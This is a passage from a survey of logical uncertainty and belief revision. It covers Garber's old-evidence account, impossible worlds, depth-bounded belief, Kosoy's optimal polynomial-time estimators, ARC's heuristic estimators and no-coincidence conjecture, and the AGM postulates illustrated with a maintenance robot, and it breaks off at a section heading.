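The even split gives the same result as ruling out "only A is true". Under the uneven split, the agent expects to find the implication mainly if both sentences are true, so the proof raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.71. Both agents started with the same probabilities for A and B and proved the same implication.

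Garber has therefore shown that old evidence can raise a scientist's confidence, but not that it should have raised Einstein's. Whether it should have depends on what Einstein expected before he did the calculation. Garber says that checking such cases would take careful historical work. He reports that Glymour, his main critic, suggested in discussion that the facts about Einstein fit Garber's account.

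A deeper worry is that Garber's condition does not fix the meaning of the atomic sentence A ⊢ B. As Garber notes, the condition would also hold if A ⊢ B meant "A and B", and an agent that learned that sentence would have to become certain of A. The condition does not ensure that implication is transitive either, so the agent can be certain that A implies B and that B implies C while doubting that A implies C. We could add transitivity and other rules, but Garber concedes that each new rule leaves the agent less freedom and brings it closer to omniscience.

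The agent must still recognise every tautology built from its atomic sentences. This is easy for a calculator with three atomic sentences, but with sixty there are more than 10^18 ways to assign truth and falsehood, and every known method of checking for tautologies needs an exponential search in the worst case.

### Which impossible worlds count

If A implies B, a world where A is true and B is false is impossible, but an agent may reasonably give it some probability until it notices the implication. However, if we admit every impossible world, coherence requires nothing, because some of those worlds make "A and B" true and A false. If we admit only possible worlds, the agent is logically omniscient again.

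It is hard to exclude only the worlds whose contradictions are easy to find. Suppose that in some world sentence 1 is true, each of the first thousand sentences implies the next, and sentence 1,001 is false. Each step in the chain is easy. If we exclude every world one easy step from a contradiction, then every world one easy step from those, and so on, we eventually exclude this world too, along with worlds whose contradictions take a lifetime to find.

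Jaakko Hintikka's normal form for first-order logic offers one way to separate the logical relations an agent has noticed from those it hasn't. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) uses it to represent sentences as vectors and to give them probabilities that reflect logical uncertainty. The normal form's basic units are descriptions of a world that cover all the ways a fixed number of individuals can be related. With the single predicate "white" and one individual at a time, there are four descriptions, because there may or may not be something white and there may or may not be something that isn't white. The description with neither is impossible, since standard logic assumes that something exists.

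If we consider two individuals at a time, we can describe an individual in eight ways, depending on whether it is white, whether there is another white thing, and whether there is another thing that isn't white. A full description specifies which of the eight have instances, so there are 2^8 = 256 full descriptions. Some are plainly contradictory, such as one in which there is a white thing, everything else is white, and yet something isn't white.

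In richer languages, a description can be impossible without containing any visible contradiction. No program can always detect this, but Huang cites a completeness result showing that, for every impossible description, all the more detailed versions contain a simple, recognisable contradiction once the agent considers enough individuals at a time. An agent could therefore treat a description as possible until these contradictions appear. This would take an enormous amount of computation, however, since even the language with the single predicate "white" has 2^512 descriptions, a number with 155 digits, when we consider three individuals at a time.

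Depth-bounded logic, which Marcello D'Agostino and others developed, limits the use of suppositions instead. At depth 0, an agent can apply simple rules to information it actually has, such as inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". At depth 1, it can also suppose that a sentence is true, then that it is false, and accept whatever follows in both cases. At depth k, it can nest such suppositions k deep. If the suppositions come only from parts of the sentences under discussion, a program can check in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows at any fixed depth. Together, the depths cover all of classical propositional logic.

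Suppose a witness reports that A or B is true, that A implies C, and that B implies C. A depth-0 agent cannot conclude C, because it has neither A nor B to work from. A depth-1 agent can conclude C, because it can suppose A and derive C, then suppose not-A, infer B, and derive C again.

Paolo Baldi and Hykel Hosni built degrees of belief on this logic in *Depth-bounded Belief Functions* (2020). Their agent has lower and upper bounds on its confidence in a sentence, and the bounds tighten as the depth increases. If the agent puts a weight of 0.8 on the witness's report and has no other information, its lower bound for C is 0 at depth 0 and 0.8 at depth 1. The upper bound is 1 at both depths, since nothing supports not-C.

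This proposal joins degrees of belief to a model of limited deduction more directly than any other of its kind. A depth-bounded agent resembles one of Konolige's believers in that it has a restricted set of inferences but can apply them any number of times, and it has the same weakness. The thousand-step chain needs no suppositions, so an agent at depth 0 counts as having noticed its conclusion.

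### Measuring incoherence

We could avoid choosing among impossible worlds by keeping the strict standard and measuring how far the agent falls short of it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence by how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning from the agent, relative to the size of the bets. In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), they apply the idea to uncertainty about mathematics. They would rather treat this uncertainty as a degree of incoherence than redefine what is possible to make it coherent.

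One version of the measure divides the bookmaker's sure win by the total stakes. Suppose the bookmaker dealing with the two agents who bet on a digit of π can rely only on the fact that the digit either is or is not a 7. The first agent then loses 5 cents per dollar staked on its two one-dollar tickets, and the second loses nothing. If the bookmaker can rely on all of arithmetic and the digit is a 7, each agent loses 90 cents per dollar. Both agents then get the same score on the strict measure, although only the first has made a mistake it could be expected to notice. To tell them apart, we must again decide which logical facts the bookmaker can rely on.

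### What to believe before the proof

The main objection to the lenient view is that it specifies what an agent should do after proving an implication, but not what the agent should believe while it only suspects one. Mathematicians spend much of their time in that state, and so would any artificial agent that has to decide which proofs are worth looking for.

The best reply is that suspicion already restricts the agent's other beliefs once A ⊢ B has a probability of its own. Garber's condition implies that

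P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(A ⊢ B) − 1

so an agent that gives 0.9 to A and 0.9 to the implication must give B at least 0.8. The agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.3 to "only A is true", which leaves at most 0.7 for A ⊢ B. If it comes to suspect the implication more strongly than that, it can no longer treat A and B as independent, even though it has proved nothing.

The agent can also revise its suspicion by ordinary conditioning on partial evidence. Suppose it is 50% confident in a conjecture and thinks that, if the conjecture is false, a search of a million cases has an even chance of finding a counterexample. If the search finds none, the agent's confidence rises to two thirds. It would need to take more care if somebody else had chosen the cases.

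This answers the objection that the view has no place for suspicion, but it does not determine the probabilities. The agent still had to decide that a false conjecture has an even chance of surviving. Garber reports that he could not find an illuminating way to describe when a hypothesis should make an implication more likely. For example, he says we would not always expect a hypothesis in biology to have any connection with Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

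A defender can say that this is equally true of empirical beliefs. Coherence does not determine how likely it is to rain tomorrow, and Garber's aim was to put logical and empirical ignorance on the same footing. In his view, not knowing the first prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. That seems right, so we should not expect coherence alone to make an agent's guesses about mathematics good. An agent that has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π could assign probability 0.99 to its being a 7 and still satisfy every requirement that Hacking or Garber imposes, though it would be badly calibrated if it treated other digits the same way.

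## Estimates built from stated heuristics and limits on computation

Two research programmes try to explain why 0.1 is a better guess than 0.99 about such a digit by looking at how the agent arrives at its number. They aim for a good estimate of a particular quantity, made with limited computation or from written arguments, rather than a probability for every sentence.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you are offers ten to one that the number is composite. You can't test it in your head, but about one number in 16 of this size is prime, and you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide this one. Ruling out a prime divisor p multiplies the probability by p/(p − 1), so the estimate becomes

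(1 / ln 7614829) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

(Kosoy rounds the first factor to 0.06 and gets 22%.) At ten-to-one odds, the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1/11, so you take it. You lose because the number is composite (271 × 28,099).

A direct calculation settles this bet within a time that both sides know in advance. There is no such time limit for "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors), since a counterexample might turn up after any length of time. Kosoy finds it much less clear that such a sentence has a meaningful probability, and so defines estimates for classes of questions.

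### Estimates that no efficient rival can beat

For each size k, Kosoy assumes a probability distribution over the questions of that size. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P takes k and x and returns a number, in time at most polynomial in k. Its error at size k is the average

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²]

over questions drawn from the distribution. P is optimal if, for every other efficient estimator Q,

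error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k)

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k.

For example, suppose an estimator must give the probability that each number from 1 to 100 is prime, and may only check whether the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. Forty numbers pass this check, and 23 of them are prime. Of the other sixty, only 2 and 5 are prime. The best estimator answers 23/40 for the first group and 2/60 for the second, with an average squared error of about 0.117, compared with 0.1875 for answering 0.25 every time. Kosoy's definition limits the estimator's computing time instead of what it may check.

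The number plate is a poor illustration of that definition, because mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002, so an optimal estimator for primality gets the answer right. Values strictly between 0 and 1 are optimal only for questions that are hard on average. Candidates for such questions come from cryptography and are based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If such functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, there are cases where no efficient program can guess a certain bit of the input from the output better than a coin toss. Kosoy proves that the constant 1/2 is then an optimal estimate of that bit.

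Optimal estimates behave like probabilities because their errors are almost uncorrelated with anything an efficient program can compute. If such a quantity did predict the error, adding a small multiple of it to the estimate would make the estimate better. For instance, suppose the true answer is yes for 40% of the questions where P outputs 0.3. A program that copied P but output 0.4 in those cases would be more accurate, so P would not be optimal. An optimal P must therefore be calibrated, at least where its output is not too rare. Kosoy also proves versions of the rules for adding the probabilities of exclusive events and for conditional probability. In one formal setting, the estimates for two questions multiply when the answer to one gives no information about the other that an efficient program could use.

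If an estimator may use a short hint that depends on k but not on the question, every class of questions has an optimal estimator under a suitable definition of small error. The hint can be the best short program for size k, though the proof gives no way to find that program. A second, more practical existence theorem applies when we can efficiently generate sample questions along with roughly unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries every sufficiently short program on the samples, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and runs it on the new question.

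Without hints, some classes have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the 10^k-th digit of π is a 7. "Always yes" and "always no" are both efficient estimators, and at every k one of them is exactly right. To match them, an optimal estimator would have to come within a negligible distance of the right answer every time, so if no fast program can do that, no optimal estimator exists. The sensible answer of 0.1 falls far short of this standard because its squared error is 0.81 whenever the digit is a 7. Kosoy's definition can justify 0.1 only if it averages over many digits of each size.

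### Independence until someone finds a relation

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the way mathematicians guess. Their work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. Suppose we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how A and B are related. We then presume that

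P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise the estimate if someone points out a relation. The mathematician Terence Tao had described essentially the same heuristic in 2012.

Estimating the number of twin primes (pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime) below a million is a good test of the presumption of independence. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so the presumption gives each pair a probability of about 1/(ln x)². Adding these up over the range gives about 6,247 pairs.

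We can then correct for divisibility, one prime at a time. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the chance that neither is divisible by p would be (1 − 1/p)². For p = 2 this is 1/4, but the real chance is 1/2, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. For larger p the real chance is 1 − 2/p, because x has to avoid two different remainders. Each correction multiplies the estimate by the real chance divided by the presumed one:

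| Divisibility by | Factor | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 6,247 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| All larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the last estimate is about 1% too high. Nobody has proved that these are the only corrections that matter in the long run, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes. But the estimated number of pairs grows without limit, so a further presumption of independence gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

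That claim is weaker than it appears. Without the corrections, the same argument assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x such that x + 1 is also prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu say that their probabilities measure only how far the count might stray by chance if the presumptions hold, not the risk that a presumption is wrong.

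Fermat's last theorem shows both kinds of uncertainty. For aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n = 4, the first estimate gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Ruling out a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled up to give others, and accounting for this lowers the chance to 1.4%. Two corrections for how fourth powers are distributed raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases lowers it to about 0.01%.

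For n = 3, the heuristic assigns probability 1 to the existence of a solution and predicts about three with a and b below a million. A search finds none, though the heuristic gives that outcome only about a 5% chance. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this identity, so the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

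The heuristic did better than Leonhard Euler on a similar question. In 1769 he conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, whereas the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest is

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴

### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

ARC aims to build a program that does this kind of reasoning by fixed rules. A heuristic estimator G takes a formal expression Y for some number and a set Π of arguments in a formal language, and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, G only evaluates the arguments it receives, and somebody else has to find them. But G always returns a number, even when the arguments fall short of the complete proof that a proof checker would need.

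*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120 as an example. With no information about the digits, the estimator G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, G should return 90.5, and a further proof that the second is 4 should bring the estimate back to 90. Once G has proofs for all twenty digits, it should return the exact sum, 78.

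Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that none of the distributions over all sentences would automatically revise the probability of the twin prime conjecture on seeing the argument above, although a system that learns from experience might come to trust such arguments. They want an estimator mainly to analyse neural networks, especially failures too rare to find by testing. Random sampling would need about 2^256 trials to tell a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, while analysing a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly.

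They want a heuristic estimator to have six properties:

- It returns c for any constant c.
- It is linear, so its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- It respects proofs. Given a suitable version of a proof that Y ≥ 0, it never returns a negative estimate of Y, whatever other arguments it has.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- The order and repetition of arguments make no difference.
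- If no argument relates X to Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, but did not show that the properties conflict. A proof either way would first need exact definitions of "irrelevant" and "relates", which they left informal.

Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that returns the midpoint of the best proved bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1, so the estimator is not linear.

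A better candidate, cumulant propagation, has every property except respect for proofs. It keeps track of averages, covariances and higher-order relations that the arguments single out, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If no argument mentions the covariance between X and Z, the method sets it to zero and calculates

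E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

The average of a square cannot be negative, but replacing every negative estimate with zero would discard information and break linearity. In this example, we could instead guess that the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not know how to extend this repair to higher-order relations without an exponential increase in computing time.

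### Errors the estimator should not be able to predict

By 2024, the heuristic estimator was still hypothetical, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed a further requirement, that it should not be able to predict its own errors. An agent that expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square-root example, an estimator that has seen only the first digit estimates the sum at 90.5. It should also give 90.5 when estimating what its own estimate will be after it sees the second digit.

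But a programmer could satisfy this equation just by adding a special rule that makes G return its current estimate whenever it has to estimate its own later output. The equation also does little to constrain G's estimates for simple inputs, since it always involves G's own code.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a test that does not refer to G's opinion of itself. Take a distribution of expressions Y and some quantity X that might predict the error. An estimator f is accurate with respect to X if

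E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

Kosoy's optimal estimators approximately meet this condition for every efficient predictor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues required it for only a few predictors. Even so, they proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for products of correlated normal variables is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computing an approximately accurate one is easier, at least under some assumptions.

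They also tried the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Linear regression on three predictors was accurate, but the estimator sometimes returned negative values for matrices with only positive entries. A more natural formula avoided this but was inaccurate. They concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed.

This shows that an estimator whose errors are unpredictable on average can still give an obviously impossible answer. It is consistent with Kosoy's existence theorems, which allow small errors and rely on hints or on samples with known answers.

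### Coincidences and explanations

Heuristic estimators would be of little use if many mathematical facts had no explanation to evaluate. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle, according to which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had already offered some informal evidence for a similar idea. From a random sample of Wikipedia's articles on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments.

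ARC later stated a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and for a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. We should expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, or roughly a thousand for n = 10, so a circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence. The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts a short explanation for every circuit with no such outputs, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

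Such an explanation need not be a proof, because the checker may also accept a few circuits that do have successes. The conjecture remains unproved. If every circuit with no successes had a short proof of that fact, an ordinary proof checker would satisfy the conjecture, so a refutation would have to show that some of these proofs are very long. That would imply P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) takes up the same question for neural networks, where we also need to know how random networks behave before we can call anything a coincidence.

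### Chosen arguments and chosen questions

In the twin prime table, the correction for divisibility by 2 is valid, but it changes the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Someone could mislead us by stopping after that correction. A proof checker can't be misled this way, because a proof establishes its conclusion no matter who supplies it.

An advocate can shift an estimate a lot by choosing which calculations to show the estimator. If a hundred calculations each give +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern, their sum is probably within about 20 of zero. But an advocate who shows the estimator only the fifty or so that gave +1 will bring its estimate to about 50. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe infinite sums for which an advocate can push the estimate as high as they like, even though the true value is finite. Letting two opposed advocates take turns does not always help.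 If a third of the terms are worth +2 before weighting and the rest −1, the advocate for a high value gains more from each argument, and the estimate can grow forever.

They reply that a full account of belief would also consider how the arguments were chosen, which a heuristic estimator does not. They hope that serious failures are limited to badly behaved quantities such as these sums, and concede that the project would otherwise be in doubt. The reply is reasonable for an agent that searches for its own arguments without favouring either side. It is much less reassuring for an agent that gets its arguments from others, who can mislead it just as much by selecting which true proofs to present.

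Kosoy's estimators have a different problem, because their guarantee holds only for the supplied distribution of questions. Suppose the friend with the number plates had picked only products of two large primes. With the same mental arithmetic, you would have given every seven-digit plate at least a 23% chance that it was prime, even though all the numbers were composite.

An agent that meets the same kind of question repeatedly can learn the distribution from experience, and Kosoy's theorem about samples shows how it could use what it learns. A new conjecture usually comes without a distribution, so a heuristic estimator has the advantage of needing only the conjecture and some arguments. But we would still have to decide whether to trust the estimator. Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose testing candidate estimators on a private collection of problems whose heuristic answers seem unlikely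 to change, though someone would have to choose those problems.

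## Revision that keeps as much of a logically closed belief set as possible

Revision deals with sentences that an agent has already accepted, whereas probabilities and heuristic estimates deal with sentences it has not settled. The maintenance robot, for example, has two base beliefs, that if the pump is running, the gauge reads high (R → H), and that the gauge does not read high (¬H). It cannot consistently add the technician's report that the pump is running (R) to these beliefs.

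AGM is the standard theory of how the robot should revise its beliefs. It is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who wrote *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had studied conditional sentences. Their agent has a belief set K that contains all of its own logical consequences. The agent accepts whatever new information it receives, stays consistent if it can, and gives up no more of K than it has to.

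The theory assumes that new information describes a world that has not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of an agent who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If she learns that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns that somebody has since put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may be lying next to it. The second case needs a separate theory of "updating". We therefore take the technician to mean that the pump was already running when the robot read the gauge.

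### The revision postulates

Write Cn(X) for everything that follows logically from X. Expansion adds a sentence φ to K and draws the consequences, whether or not they conflict:

K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ})

Revision, written K * φ, also has to avoid contradictions. It has six basic postulates and two supplementary ones:

- Closure: K * φ = Cn(K * φ). The agent ends up with a belief set again.
- Success: φ ∈ K * φ. The agent accepts the new information.
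- Inclusion: K * φ ⊆ K + φ. The agent adopts nothing that its old beliefs and the new information do not jointly imply.
- Vacuity: if ¬φ ∉ K, then K * φ = K + φ. If there is no conflict, the agent gives up nothing.
- Consistency: if φ is consistent, so is K * φ. Only an impossible input can make the agent inconsistent.
- Extensionality: if φ ↔ ψ is a logical truth, then K * φ = K * ψ. The wording of the information makes no difference.
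- Superexpansion: K * (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K * φ) + ψ. By learning two things together, the agent gains nothing that it could not get by learning the first and then adding the second.
- Subexpansion: if ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then (K * φ) + ψ ⊆ K * (φ ∧ ψ). If ψ is compatible with the result of learning φ, the agent loses nothing by learning both together.

Hans Rott found a more intuitive condition that is equivalent to the last two, given the other six. Under this condition, an agent that learns "φ or ψ" always ends up with the beliefs it would have had after learning φ, the beliefs it would have had after learning ψ, or exactly the beliefs those two outcomes share.

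### Contraction and the Levi identity

Contraction, written K ÷ φ, removes φ without putting anything in its place. It has its own six basic postulates. The result must be a belief set, contain only sentences from K, and leave out φ unless φ is a logical truth. If φ was not in K to begin with, nothing changes, and equivalent sentences get the same treatment. The sixth postulate, Recovery, limits what the agent can lose:

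K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ

If the agent gives up φ and then adds it again, it must get back everything it believed before.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of contraction and expansion:

K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

To accept that the pump is running, the robot first stops believing that it is not running, and then adds R. If it added R first, its belief set would contain every sentence, and it could no longer tell its original beliefs from the rest.

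The robot's belief set contains ¬R, since ¬R follows from R → H and ¬H. There are three standard ways to decide which other beliefs to give up along with ¬R.

### Remainders, entrenchment and rankings

Partial meet contraction starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply the rejected sentence, which are called remainders. If R and H are the only atomic sentences, and we count equivalent sentences as one, the robot's belief set has eight members. Rejecting ¬R gives two remainders, one containing "the pump is running if and only if the gauge reads high" and its consequences, and the other containing "the gauge does not read high" and its consequences. A selection function chooses the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences that all the chosen remainders share.

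If the robot selects the first remainder and adds R, it keeps its rule about the gauge and concludes that the gauge reads high. If it selects the second, it keeps its reading and gives up the rule. If it selects both, contraction leaves only the sentence "if the gauge reads high, the pump is running" and logical truths. After adding R, the robot then believes that the pump is running and has no opinion about the gauge.

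Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to lose them. He suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, so that an agent would usually give up a single observation before a law of nature. If φ implies ψ, then φ can be at most as entrenched as ψ, because an agent that gives up ψ must give up φ too. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences the agent does not believe rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest.

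When the agent gives up φ, it keeps another belief ψ if and only if "φ or ψ" is more entrenched than φ (unless φ is a logical truth, in which case it keeps everything). This condition tests whether the agent would still hold ψ if it found that φ was false. When the robot gives up "the pump is not running", it keeps its rule if the rule is more entrenched than that belief, because "the pump is not running, or the rule holds" is equivalent to the rule.

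The third method ranks possible worlds by how plausible the agent finds them. Adam Grove developed it in 1988 with a system of nested spheres around the agent's beliefs, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave it a particularly simple form for languages with finitely many atomic sentences. As Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, explain, Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a revision method satisfies the postulates if and only if we can assign every belief set a ranking of the worlds such that

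- the worlds in which all the agent's current beliefs are true, and only those, have the lowest rank;
- after learning φ, the agent believes whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where φ is true.

A ranking can contain ties but must place every pair of worlds in some order. The robot currently believes that the pump is off and the gauge is low (meaning not high), so that world has rank 0. Here are three ways to rank the others:

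| World | Trust the rule | Trust the gauge | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump off, gauge low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump running, gauge high | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Pump off, gauge high | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pump running, gauge low | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief about the gauge after learning R | High | Low | None |

When the robot that trusts its rule learns R, it discards both worlds in which the pump is off. The remaining worlds have ranks 1 and 3, so it moves to the world with rank 1 and believes that the pump is running and the gauge is high. For the robot that trusts its gauge, the gauge is low in the world with rank 1, so it believes that the pump is running and the gauge is low. In the last column, the two remaining worlds tie, so the robot believes only what is true in both. These three outcomes are the same as before because each ranking corresponds to a choice of remainders.

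Rankings also show how firmly the agent holds each belief. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) defines an agent as believing a sentence with degree of conviction x when the sentence is true in every world of rank x or below. The robot in the first column believes its rule with degree 2, since the rule is false only in the world of rank 3, but its belief about the gauge has only degree 0.

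### What the representation theorems show

The best argument for AGM is that these methods start from different ideas but permit the same revisions. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that a contraction satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some selection among remainders produces it. Such results are called representation theorems. The contraction also satisfies two supplementary postulates about giving up conjunctions if and only if it can be produced by always selecting the best remainders according to a transitive ordering. Entrenchment orderings and rankings of worlds produce this same narrower class of contractions. The Levi identity turns these contractions into the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates.

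An agent that satisfies the postulates must rank worlds, even though the postulates never mention them. We can work out the ranking from the agent's revisions. To compare two worlds u and v, we ask what the agent would believe after learning that one of them is actual. If it would believe that u is actual, then u has the lower rank.

These comparisons also never form a cycle. Suppose the agent preferred u to v, v to w, and w to u, and let it learn that one of the three is actual. By Consistency, its new beliefs must leave at least one of them open, say u. The supplementary postulates then imply that it would also leave u open if it learned "w or u". But preferring w to u means that it would settle on w. The same argument works if it leaves v or w open instead.

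Research on default reasoning provides further support. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, read "the agent would believe β after learning α" as "if α, then normally β". They show that, under the AGM postulates, these defaults obey the rules for rational default inference that Lehmann had earlier helped to develop. Rational inference requires only that a default still hold when we add a condition that the agent had no reason to rule out. For example, if birds normally fly but are not normally brown, we can conclude that brown birds normally fly only if we also know that birds are not normally some other colour.

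The theorems establish that AGM revisions form a natural class, but some members of that class are terrible ways to revise beliefs. Suppose an agent responds to every conflict by believing only the new information and its consequences. The robot would then forget the way to its charging station when it learned that the pump is running. This method satisfies all eight postulates because it is the method in the table's last column, with every world outside the agent's beliefs tied. When φ contradicts K, K + φ contains every sentence, so Inclusion allows any result, and Vacuity does not apply. Freund and Lehmann observe that the postulates do not seem to require the agent to keep old beliefs in these cases.

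Freund and Lehmann propose an additional postulate, under which two agents who both believe ¬φ must have identical beliefs after learning φ, whatever else they disagreed about. They admit that this provokes a negative reaction at first, but they prove that it is consistent with the other eight postulates and argue that it belongs with them in the AGM framework. Anyone who finds the postulate unacceptable has a reason to want more structure than a belief set provides.

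An agent that took "keep as much as possible" literally would always keep a single remainder, and after any conflict it would settle on a single world. It would then have an opinion on every question its language could express, so the robot might form a belief about tomorrow's weather after learning that a pump is running. To avoid this, AGM lets the agent keep what several remainders have in common.

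A better remedy is to protect beliefs that have nothing to do with the input. Rohit Parikh and others divide a belief set into parts that share no atomic sentences, and require the agent to keep the parts unrelated to the input unchanged. This requirement is compatible with the AGM postulates, and it would preserve the robot's belief about the route to the charging station. It could not help the robot choose between its rule and its gauge reading, because both concern the gauge.

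### Recovery

Philosophers have disputed Recovery more than any other postulate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he gives up his belief that she had a child. Later, he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under Recovery, he must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for that was the novel.

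This happens because the reader's belief set also contained the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". He believed it only because he believed the novel, but the conditional does not imply that she had a child, and Recovery requires him to keep it. Once he learns that she had a child, he must again conclude from the conditional that she had a son and a daughter.

It is difficult to drop Recovery without causing other problems. A postulate that looks weaker allows the agent to give up ψ only if ψ contributes in some way to K's implying φ, but for belief sets this postulate implies Recovery. Another proposal is Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal, in which the agent keeps ψ only if ψ is more entrenched than φ. The reader then loses the troublesome conditional, but an agent who uses this method can also lose unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes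 that her car is outside her house and, more firmly, that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she can't give up her belief about Shakespeare without also giving up the less entrenched belief about her car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes constructing a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem. Contraction of belief bases avoids Recovery more easily, because a base need not contain conditionals that the agent never held in their own right.

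The dispute over Recovery matters less for revision than for contraction. An agent that gives up ¬φ stops ruling out some worlds where φ is true. Without Recovery, it might also stop ruling out some additional worlds where φ is false. But when it then adds φ, it rules out every world where φ is false, including these. So severe withdrawal and AGM contraction lead to the same revisions when they use the same ranking. Recovery is a serious problem for an agent that, like the reader, gives up a belief and goes some time without replacing it, but it does not count against AGM as a theory of how to accept new information.

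### Whether new information should always win

The success postulate requires the robot to believe the technician regardless of what it already believes. It even requires an agent that hears a contradiction to accept it, and therefore to believe every sentence. Freund and Lehmann say that the policy of giving precedence to new information is "obviously not the right one in every situation", and that AGM assumes the agent has some good reason to prefer the new information.

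Methods of non-prioritised revision drop this assumption. David Makinson's screened revision gives the agent a core of beliefs that it cannot revise. If the input contradicts the core, the agent rejects the input. Otherwise, the agent revises its other beliefs to accommodate it. If the robot's core contains its gauge reading but not its rule, the robot can accept the technician's report that the pump is running, but must then give up the rule. If the core contains both, the robot must reject the report.

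In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only inputs from a set of credible sentences and ignores the rest. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of an input. If the technician says that the pump has been running at full speed since noon, the robot may accept only that the pump is running. Some merging methods treat the old beliefs and the new information equally, regardless of which came first.

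These methods answer the objection by separating the decision to accept a report from the belief changes that follow, which AGM can then govern. But for an agent with conflicting sources, the decision is usually harder than the changes, and someone still has to specify which beliefs belong to the core or which inputs are credible.

### Where the ranking comes from

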